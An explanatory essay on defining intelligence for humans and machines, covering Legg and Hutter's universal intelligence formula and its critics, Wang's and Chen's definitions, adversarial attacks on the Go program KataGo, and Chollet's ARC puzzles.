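Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to discover which actions bring rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but this would have limited each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would have excluded agents without language.

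Suppose a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and guess differently.

Success in a single environment can be misleading. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore judge an agent by its average performance over many environments.

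### The formula

The score, which they call *universal intelligence*, is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(–*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
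- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Σ means that the products are added up over *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

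Legg and Hutter limit the total reward an environment can give, so they don't have to decide how much later rewards matter. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 and the second only 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards matter, and in Legg and Hutter's measure each environment determines this by its schedule for giving reward.

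*K* measures the length of the shortest description of something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a very short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has a very high *K* because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the total. The environments cannot all have the same weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of *Occam's razor*, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated rule, 2*k*⁴ – 20*k*³ + 70*k*² – 98*k* + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Agents that prefer simple explanations will, on average, do well in the environments with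 the most weight.

*AIXI*, a theoretical agent Hutter devised earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it.

### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

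| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |

The specialist scores higher, although it fails completely in two of the three environments, because the one it has mastered has more weight than the other two together. Now suppose A has a complexity of 3 bits and C has a complexity of 1 bit. The specialist's score falls to 1/8, or 0.125. The generalist still scores 0.4375 because it does equally well in every environment, so it now ranks above the specialist even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

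Legg and Hutter expect most real specialised systems to score badly on their measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a high reward in chess, but chess has little weight in the measure because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. The learner takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

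### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The order of A and C by complexity could reverse because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program for chess might be one word long in a language with a built-in command for the game, but in most languages a programmer would have to spell out how every piece moves. The formula therefore needs a *reference machine*, a particular computer with its own language, for measuring *K*.

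The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, because each bit added to *K* halves a weight. Mathematicians often regard the choice as harmless because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most that program's length to *K*. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a string with a trillion random digits. In the formula, however, the swap in the example changed two complexities by only 2 bits each, which made one weight four times as large and the other a quarter of what it was. A difference of 20 bits would change a weight by a factor of about a million.

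Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on a single environment. For any environment, Hibbard describes a machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces that environment, which gives it a weight of one half. Every other program must begin with a long row of zeros, so the combined weight of all other environments can be made arbitrarily small. An agent's score on this machine is therefore almost exactly half of what it earns in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to 0.5 and the simple learner scores close to zero.

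Hibbard points out that even AIXI can be outscored. Someone could design an environment that gives it no reward for, say, its first thousand moves and gives another agent the full reward. On a reference machine that favours this environment, the other agent can score higher than the AIXI designed for a different machine. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself went further, concluding that scores on this measure are entirely subjective because they depend on the reference machine.

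Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They suggested allowing only very simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly capable agents. This would exclude Hibbard's contrived machine. But it would still require a way to decide which machines are simpler, and they admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

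Equal weights would not solve the problem either. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to the same state, and gave the same weight to all those of the same size. He proved that every agent then gets the same score. Every environment that rewards a given choice has a counterpart that is identical up to that point but doesn't reward it, so experience doesn't help an agent predict which choices will be rewarded. A measure can therefore rank agents only if it gives some kinds of environment more weight than others.

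Hibbard suggested generating environments with an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, because numerical programs tend to resemble the physical world. He also set a minimum length for the programs, so that a few very short ones could not dominate the result. Such a measure would be less universal, but probably closer to what people mean by intelligence, since they acquired the concept in the physical world.

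### Intelligence as a matter of degree

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence places agents on a scale, but the scale has no dividing point like the neutral point of 7 on the pH scale, which separates acids from alkalis. Someone has to add a threshold before the measure can be used to decide whether an agent is intelligent.

Zero is too low a threshold for intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure. An agent that acts completely at random scores above zero, because some environments give a reward whatever the agent does. A thermostat also scores above zero, and would score especially well in an environment that rewarded warmth. If any positive score were enough, the random agent would count as intelligent even though its actions are not directed at anything, so it does not meet even the minimal reading of goal-directed adaptive behaviour.

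Legg and Hutter's formula does not set a score above which an agent counts as intelligent. If the random agent's score were the threshold, the simple learner with its table would pass it. Legg and Hutter also describe slightly better versions of this learner. One remembers its last two moves, so it can discover that alternating between "up" and "down" brings a reward. Another looks two steps ahead, so it will give up the small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide and climb to the top, because the ride down is worth more. The scores rise with each improvement.

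A threshold can't be set at the human level, because nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter speculate that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Any threshold would also have to specify a reference machine, because an agent that passed on one might fail on another. Critics who deny that intelligence has a single scale would object to the measure itself.

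Still, the formula makes the broad reading more precise. An agent can score very high only if it does well in most of the environments that carry weight, and on any reasonable machine these will be numerous and varied. Such an agent has a much stronger claim to intelligence than a thermostat, even if nobody can say exactly where between the two intelligence begins.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can calculate an agent's score, because no general method can find the shortest program for an environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter one produces, and some of these run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will ever stop.

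Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although no finite set of tests can establish this. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

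A practical test could instead run an agent in a large sample of computer-generated environments and use a version of *K* that also accounts for running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar with letter puzzles in his *C-test*. In one of the easier puzzles, people have to work out what follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and in a harder one, what follows c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d). People who took the test got results that seemed reasonable. But the C-test only measures prediction, and universal intelligence also depends on how an agent acts.

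The comparison with randomness answers the complaint about calculation well, but it doesn't help with the choice of language. A tester can reduce sampling error by adding environments, but has to choose a language before generating the first one.

Another objection is that the reward comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter concede that in people reward is generated internally, not supplied by the universe, as when someone feels pain on touching a hot stove. They put the reward outside the agent's control because an agent that could set its own reward would always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. Employees can pursue goals set by others and still act intelligently, so an external goal does not seem to rule out intelligence in an agent.

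The more serious difficulty is that an agent may not care about the reward. Chen's example is a child who dislikes marshmallows but takes part in an experiment that offers them as a prize. Similarly, a person may play a puzzle game for enjoyment while a program plays only for points. A low score may therefore reflect indifference rather than inability. This is an objection to treating a high score as necessary for intelligence, but not to treating it as sufficient.

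Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that some systems, such as image generators, have no clear environment, goal or reward. One can treat an image generator as an agent whose action is to produce a picture and whose reward is a judge's rating. But the judge's taste then determines the result, and the formula adds little to asking whether the pictures are good.

The last objection is that the formula does not measure how an agent works. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous list, could get a high score. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as the agent solves a huge range of problems. Understanding and consciousness likewise matter to them only if they affect performance.

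Hibbard notes that on any reference machine a finite number of environments determines almost all of an agent's score. Total reward in each environment is limited, so an agent can expect to earn nearly all of its reward there within some finite time. A large enough table of AIXI's first moves would therefore score almost as high as AIXI. Anyone who agrees with Block that looking up answers is not intelligent must conclude that a nearly perfect score is not sufficient for intelligence. Someone who defends the score as sufficient only for real machines can set the table aside, as they can Block's original machine.

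### Wang's insufficient knowledge and resources

The formula also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter consider any mention of limited resources in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". The mention adds nothing if every real system has limited resources, but if some future computer escaped those limits, the definition would exclude it, and it would be odd to call such a powerful machine unintelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

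Pei Wang disagrees, since he defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. As Wang explains in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and resources are insufficient when it can't afford to carry one out. The system must therefore meet three conditions:

- It is *finite*, so it can process and remember only so much.
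- It works in *real time*, which means that new tasks may arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless.
- It is *open*, so it must deal with whatever anyone tells it or asks of it, even if this contradicts what it believes or goes beyond its present skills.

A nurse in an emergency department works under all three. Patients arrive at any time with any complaint, and she has to treat them before she knows everything she would like to.

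"Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for every sum it accepts, and it rejects the rest with an error message, so Wang would not call it intelligent. He contrasts intelligence with fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. An ordinary sorting program, however useful, has no intelligence by his definition.

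Wang also understands adaptation as an attempt rather than a result. A system adapts if it uses past experience to prepare for the future, even if the future turns out differently and the preparation fails. The intelligent player in the story of the ten-dollar notes was adapting when he said yes in the thirteenth round. Legg and Hutter would agree that his choice was intelligent, but they allow for bad luck by averaging over many environments, whereas Wang looks at the reason for the choice.

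The two approaches therefore classify some of the earlier cases differently. Wang's definition excludes Block's machine, which has a stored reply for every possible remark and so doesn't need to adapt, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula could give it a high score. The thermostat fails Wang's definition because its rule never changes. The homeostat probably fails too, since it responded to trouble by trying random settings and did not use experience to predict anything. *Stentor*, the single-celled pond creature, has a better claim because it is finite, lives in real time and responded differently to a stream of particles after experience.

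If *Stentor* qualifies, critics such as Gignac and Szodorai will say the definition is still too broad. Wang replies that intelligence comes in degrees, and that one system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire more forms of knowledge, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently. He offers no formula for combining these, so his definition is less exact than Legg and Hutter's. Like theirs, it also lacks a threshold.

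Wang objects to Legg and Hutter's approach because every intelligence test has at least an implicit time limit. He adds that people don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, which is roughly what AIXI does. This seems right about ordinary usage, since we would call a burglar who opens a safe by trying every combination patient rather than intelligent. The rat example shows only that a smaller brain does not make the same abilities more intelligent, so it doesn't prove that how a problem is solved is irrelevant.

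He is less convincing when he says that an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework can change its rewards but not its environment. An environment's response can depend on everything the agent has done, so the agent that climbs the slide does end up at the top. It can't change the underlying rule that connects actions to consequences, just as people can't change the laws of physics.

### Chen's comparison of six definitions

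Chen's 2026 paper uses Carnap's four requirements to compare six definitions of intelligence and find one that works for both humans and machines. The fifth definition, from the AI researcher François Chollet, equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

| Intelligence as | Main strength, according to Chen | Main weakness, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Very useful in research on humans | A machine can do well on the tests and badly elsewhere |
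| Solving complex problems | Close to how researchers already test AI | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Very simple | Human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
| Adapting to environments | Simple and widely accepted | Includes too many living things |
| Learning efficiently | Directs attention to how systems learn | Children may count as more intelligent than adults |
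| Predicting | Easy to test | Weather forecasting systems would qualify |

Chen places both Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's under adaptation. To support this group, Chen cites a survey in which 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions in the survey. That is impressive in a field with so little agreement, but it shows only which definition the respondents found acceptable.

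Chen argues that the group is too broad, citing viruses that infect several species, tardigrades that survive freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders that approach different prey in different ways. The first two examples do not show this. Viruses adapt to new hosts by evolution, and Wang's definition covers only changes an individual makes in response to its own experience. A frozen tardigrade endures its environment without achieving a variety of goals. The spider is a better example, but many people would credit it with a little intelligence.

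Chen also argues that definitions based on adaptation overemphasise reactions to the present and so undervalue planning. That may be true of simpler definitions, but Legg and Hutter's formula counts all the reward an agent will ever earn, so the agent that plans to climb the slide outscores the one that rests at the bottom. But Chen is right that no one can test an agent in every environment, and that success may be a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

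Chen's own proposal defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The requirement to benefit excludes weather forecasting systems, which gain nothing from their forecasts. It also distinguishes between people who foresee the same thing. Suppose two women expect a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Chen considers the second more intelligent because she makes better use of the same prediction.

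On this definition, goal-directed adaptive behaviour is intelligent only if the agent's success depends on its predictions. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting anything, so it does not qualify. The definition can be hard to apply, because an observer who sees only behaviour may be unable to tell whether an agent foresaw a good result or was lucky. Benefit is also hard to judge. Chen admits that whether an animal is intelligent to lick its wound depends partly on whether the observer thinks licking helps it heal. With a machine, someone also has to decide what counts as a benefit to it. Legg and Hutter avoided that question by making the reward part of the environment.

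## Superhuman Go programs and their failures

Deep Blue judged chess positions by rules that its engineers had written. The strongest Go programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves, and they play far better than any human. They pursue a single goal and became good at it through experience, so critics of the criterion can't dismiss them as easily as they can a thermostat. But they lose to a trick that a novice can easily learn to defend against.

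In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned to imitate the moves of human experts. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

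### How a program learns from its own games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It had no human games to imitate. They gave it the rules, and it started by playing at random. It combines a search with a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers.

For each position, the network produces a probability for every possible move and a forecast, *v*, of the result, from –1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average *v* of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search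 has tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives the highest probabilities, and turns to others when those lead to bad positions.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. The search tries the first, finds a strong reply to it, and ends up spending 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on the second. The program will then probably play the second move. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

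(*z* – *v*)² – Σ *s*(*m*) log *p*(*m*)

Here *z* is the actual result, *s*(*m*) is the share of the search's simulations that went to move *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the network's own probability for that move. The first part shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the result, and the second shrinks as the network's probabilities get closer to those shares. In the example, the network will give the second move a much higher probability next time. A better network also improves the next search, which gives the network better data to learn from.

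After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, call such discoveries "moments of creativity". But the program was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn.

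KataGo, which anyone can download, learns in much the same way. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that its main training run took 19 days and 4.2 million games on at most 28 graphics processors. A new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games. Wu gave KataGo some inputs designed for Go, but no human games or advice on strategy.

### Whether the finished program still adapts

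If the criterion is read as requiring learning, training clearly meets it within this one game, because past games improve later play. Training also improves on Ashby's homeostat, which lost each solution when it found another. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero progressed smoothly, without the forgetting that earlier research had suggested.

When training ends, the network's weights stop changing. The finished program still adapts in the weak sense, since it runs a new search after every move and changes its plans with the position. Unlike Block's machine, it doesn't look up its replies. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and 4.9 million games of around 200 moves contain only about a billion, so the program has to handle new positions in almost every game. But it learns nothing from a defeat, so it won't adjust its play if it faces the same opponent again.

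KataGo also makes little allowance for who its opponent is, because its search uses its own network to predict the other player's replies. This may help to explain why Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 after starting each game with a two-stone advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin had studied KataGo for months, and some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones. He said that even when the program is behind, "it doesn't take desperate risks". A human expert who was behind might set traps, but KataGo has less reason to do so because its search assumes that the opponent will reply as well as it would. Shin said he wasn't confident of beating it consistently with the same advantage, so the match shows that a person can adapt to KataGo, but not that the gap has closed.

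The learning reading doesn't specify whether the learning has to continue. Some people with severe amnesia form no lasting memories of new events but still do well on intelligence tests. So the fact that the finished program has stopped learning isn't enough reason to deny that it is intelligent.

### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for hidden weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, and its search used the results to predict KataGo's moves.

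A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. These wins were partly due to the scoring rules, because KataGo lost points because of stones that human players would normally agree to remove. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost the next 1,000 games.

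The researchers trained a new adversary against this protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

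The new adversary also beat KataGo without the extra rule, even when KataGo searched far more positions than it needed to outplay any human:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a fast home computer.

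Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary still loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An ordinary player of its strength should never beat either one.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games on a public server against a top-ranked version of KataGo. He even won after giving it nine stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

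### Attempts at defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 games in one test against a new network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

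Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. An adversary that used a larger, longer ring won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a different weakness in an earlier network, which would pointlessly give away two stones when the rules would then prevent it from taking one back.

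Their second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had practised against. But the final adversary still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, from outside the arms race, needed less than 5% of KataGo's training computation to win 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the training had given some protection.

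KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suggested that it had learned a local way to judge whether stones were safe, which failed for large rings. To test this explanation, the third defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* used a program with a *vision transformer*, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimated that the program played at the level of the best humans. It still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, and it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board.

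Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes, because its opponent has the same habits. They also suggest a defence that would keep updating the program while attackers look for a weakness, so that it would continue to learn after its initial training.

The trick still seems to work. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, covers an August 2026 live stream by Ke Jie, a former world champion who had lost to AlphaGo. He said that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing like fools, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. His remarks are weaker evidence than the experiments, but they come from someone who once called AlphaGo flawless.

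### What the failures show

A critic may conclude that KataGo never understood Go, because it can fail to detect that its own stones are surrounded, and surrounding stones to capture them is the basic idea of the game. Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs like KataGo fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples of it. The attacks they tried differed in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, but learning to stop one attack did not reliably help KataGo stop the next.

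Research on Nim, a much simpler game, suggests the same thing. Players take turns removing matches from heaps, and mathematicians know an exact rule for the best move in every position. Someone who knows the rule can apply it to heaps of any size. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study which found that learning patterns was not enough to master the game. KataGo may likewise have learned what endangered stones usually look like without learning the general idea of being surrounded.

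This failure is good evidence that KataGo lacks one general concept, but weaker evidence that it has no intelligence. In ordinary positions, it judges captures well enough to beat every professional. People also make systematic mistakes, such as seeing two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion, and nobody concludes from this that they can't see.

The attacks show that KataGo is better at the kinds of position that arise between strong players than at Go as a whole. This weakness is within Go, so it is distinct from KataGo's already known inability to play other games.

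Wang and colleagues describe the weaknesses as blind spots, and point out that a program must have some because nobody can compute perfect play in so complex a game. This one was also hard to find; players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting it. The adversary could practise as often as needed against a copy that never changed, an advantage no human opponent has. Someone who could do the same with a human champion, resetting the champion's memory before every game, might well find a trick that worked every time.

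But a real champion remembers earlier games. After losing a large group in this way, they would probably be suspicious the next time, and after a few defeats they would ask what was going wrong. KataGo, which did not change between games, lost 973 out of 1,000 while searching 4,096 positions per move. An intelligent agent can have a blind spot, but being unable to discover it through repeated failure is a serious limitation, and interpreting "adaptive" as "able to learn" helps to identify that limitation.

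### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai have a different reason to deny that such programs are intelligent. They extend their definition of human intelligence to machines, defining artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by computation. To measure it, they would give the system a standardised task that it had never practised and that had objectively correct answers.

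The attacks are less damaging than they first appear, because Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as a "maximal" capacity. Their definition concerns the best a system can do, whereas an adversary searches for the situation in which a program plays worst. Intelligence tests don't contain problems chosen because a particular person will get them wrong. Under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, the obstacle to calling KataGo intelligent is that Go isn't new to it.

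They distinguish intelligence from *achievement*, which is how far someone has realised their potential in a particular field through instruction or practice, and from *expertise*, which is mastery after extensive practice. Passing the bar examination is an achievement, but the examination isn't an intelligence test, because law graduates study for it. They conclude that AI systems have so far given better evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence.

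Their most striking example is memory for digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After some 250 hours of practice, two college students did far better: D.D. could repeat 68 and S.F. could repeat 82. D.D. reached 106 after a further 350 hours. In other research, people who trained their memory for digits did not improve at remembering letters, and practice with digits on a screen did not even improve memory for spoken digits. Being able to repeat 82 digits is therefore not a sign of extraordinary general ability.

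By Gignac and Szodorai's standard, the finished KataGo program is an expert. Its skill at Go doesn't help it with chess, and what it learned about one kind of ring helped it little with another. It constantly meets new positions, but Gignac and Szodorai also exclude practice on *similar* problems, so a new position in a familiar game would not be enough to show intelligence.

The distinction applies less well to the process that produced the expert. Gignac and Szodorai complain that developers often train AI systems on the content of the tests, but nobody gave AlphaGo Zero the answers. The two students differed in a similar way. S.F., a keen runner, worked out for himself that he could remember groups of digits as race times, and D.D. learned the method from him. Both became experts, but S.F. also solved a new problem, which we couldn't tell from his digit span alone. AlphaGo Zero is more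 like S.F. in this respect. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

Gignac and Szodorai could reply that Go was new to AlphaGo Zero only at the start, when it played at random, and was familiar by the time it played well. A human beginner also plays badly, but not at random, because she already knows something about fences and being trapped. She also needs far fewer games to play well. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, and AlphaGo Zero played more than 22 times as many in three days.

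This reply works for their test, which allows no practice, but not for their more general definition, which sets no limit on how long a system may take to achieve a novel goal. By that definition, the learning system has some claim to intelligence, because it has achieved more than one such goal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the same system, starting from random play for each game, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. This is still a long way from the broad reading, because all three games have exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can easily play them millions of times. The finished Go program has a weaker claim than the learning system, because it would have to be retrained to play a new game.

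## ARC-AGI tests of adapting to new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a particular task. His argument relies on distinguishing a learning system from the finished program it produces. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed a set of puzzles to do this.

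### How developers buy skill

Someone who plays chess well is almost certainly intelligent, because people have to use general abilities to learn the game. A machine may instead get its skill from knowledge its developers wrote into it, as Deep Blue did, or from more and more training examples.

Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well. It resembles Block's machine, except that it can also respond to situations slightly different from those it has stored, so it needs far fewer entries. But adding examples never makes it better at handling situations unlike those examples.

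OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, shows the same weakness. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players, but it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

If Chollet is right, goal-directed behaviour that suits the circumstances is not enough for intelligence, because developers might have produced it by building in knowledge or supplying large amounts of training data. Suppose an engineer solves a problem from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

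### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks. To judge this, an observer has to take three things into account:

- *Priors* are the relevant information the system has before it starts on a task.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives during practice, as long as that information is still new to the system.
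- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far a good solution has to go beyond the simplest one that would have worked in practice. It runs from 0 to 1.

A task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on new cases. Suppose a learner sees that –0.75 is labelled "no" and 0.15 is labelled "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes", but this fails if the next number is –0.1 and the right answer is "yes". A learner that kept both examples and compared the new number with the nearest one would get it right.

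The contribution of each task to a system's score is roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Here "value" is how much the observer cares about the task. The full formula averages over tasks and over the courses of practice a system might go through. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it measures information by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

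Suppose two programs learn a new card game to the same standard. Both have priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The fast learner needs 10 games, which give it an experience of 0.5. The slow learner needs 100, because it has to see the same information several times to learn it, and its experience comes to 1.1. If value and skill are both 1, the fast learner scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1 and the slow one 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The fast learner is twice as intelligent on this task, although a match between the two would probably be even. Playing the other 90 games as well wouldn't lower the fast learner's score, since it would learn nothing new from them.

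A third program, given a complete strategy by its programmer, would score about zero however well it played, because it would have nothing left to generalise. A thermostat and Block's machine would score about zero for the same reason.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised too, so a test has to specify the range of tasks that matter, and he chose those that matter to people.

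Chollet's definition doesn't mention goals. He assumes that the system is trying to do well and doesn't try to explain why. He offers the definition as a useful one for guiding research, not as the "one true" definition, so it is an explication in Carnap's sense.

### Solving one puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is now known as ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured squares on grids of up to 30 by 30. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, with one grid from before a change and one from after it. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to work out the size of the "after" grid and draw it from scratch. In the original version, the solver had three attempts and every square had to be right.

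In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Suppose it moves three squares down in the first example and five squares left in the second. A solver might proceed as follows:

1. Group the coloured squares into two objects.
2. Compare the grids, and notice that the blue object stays where it is while the red one keeps its shape but moves.
3. Try the rule "move three squares down", which fits the first example but not the second.
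4. Try the rule "move towards the blue object until they touch", which fits them all.
5. Apply this rule to the new grid.

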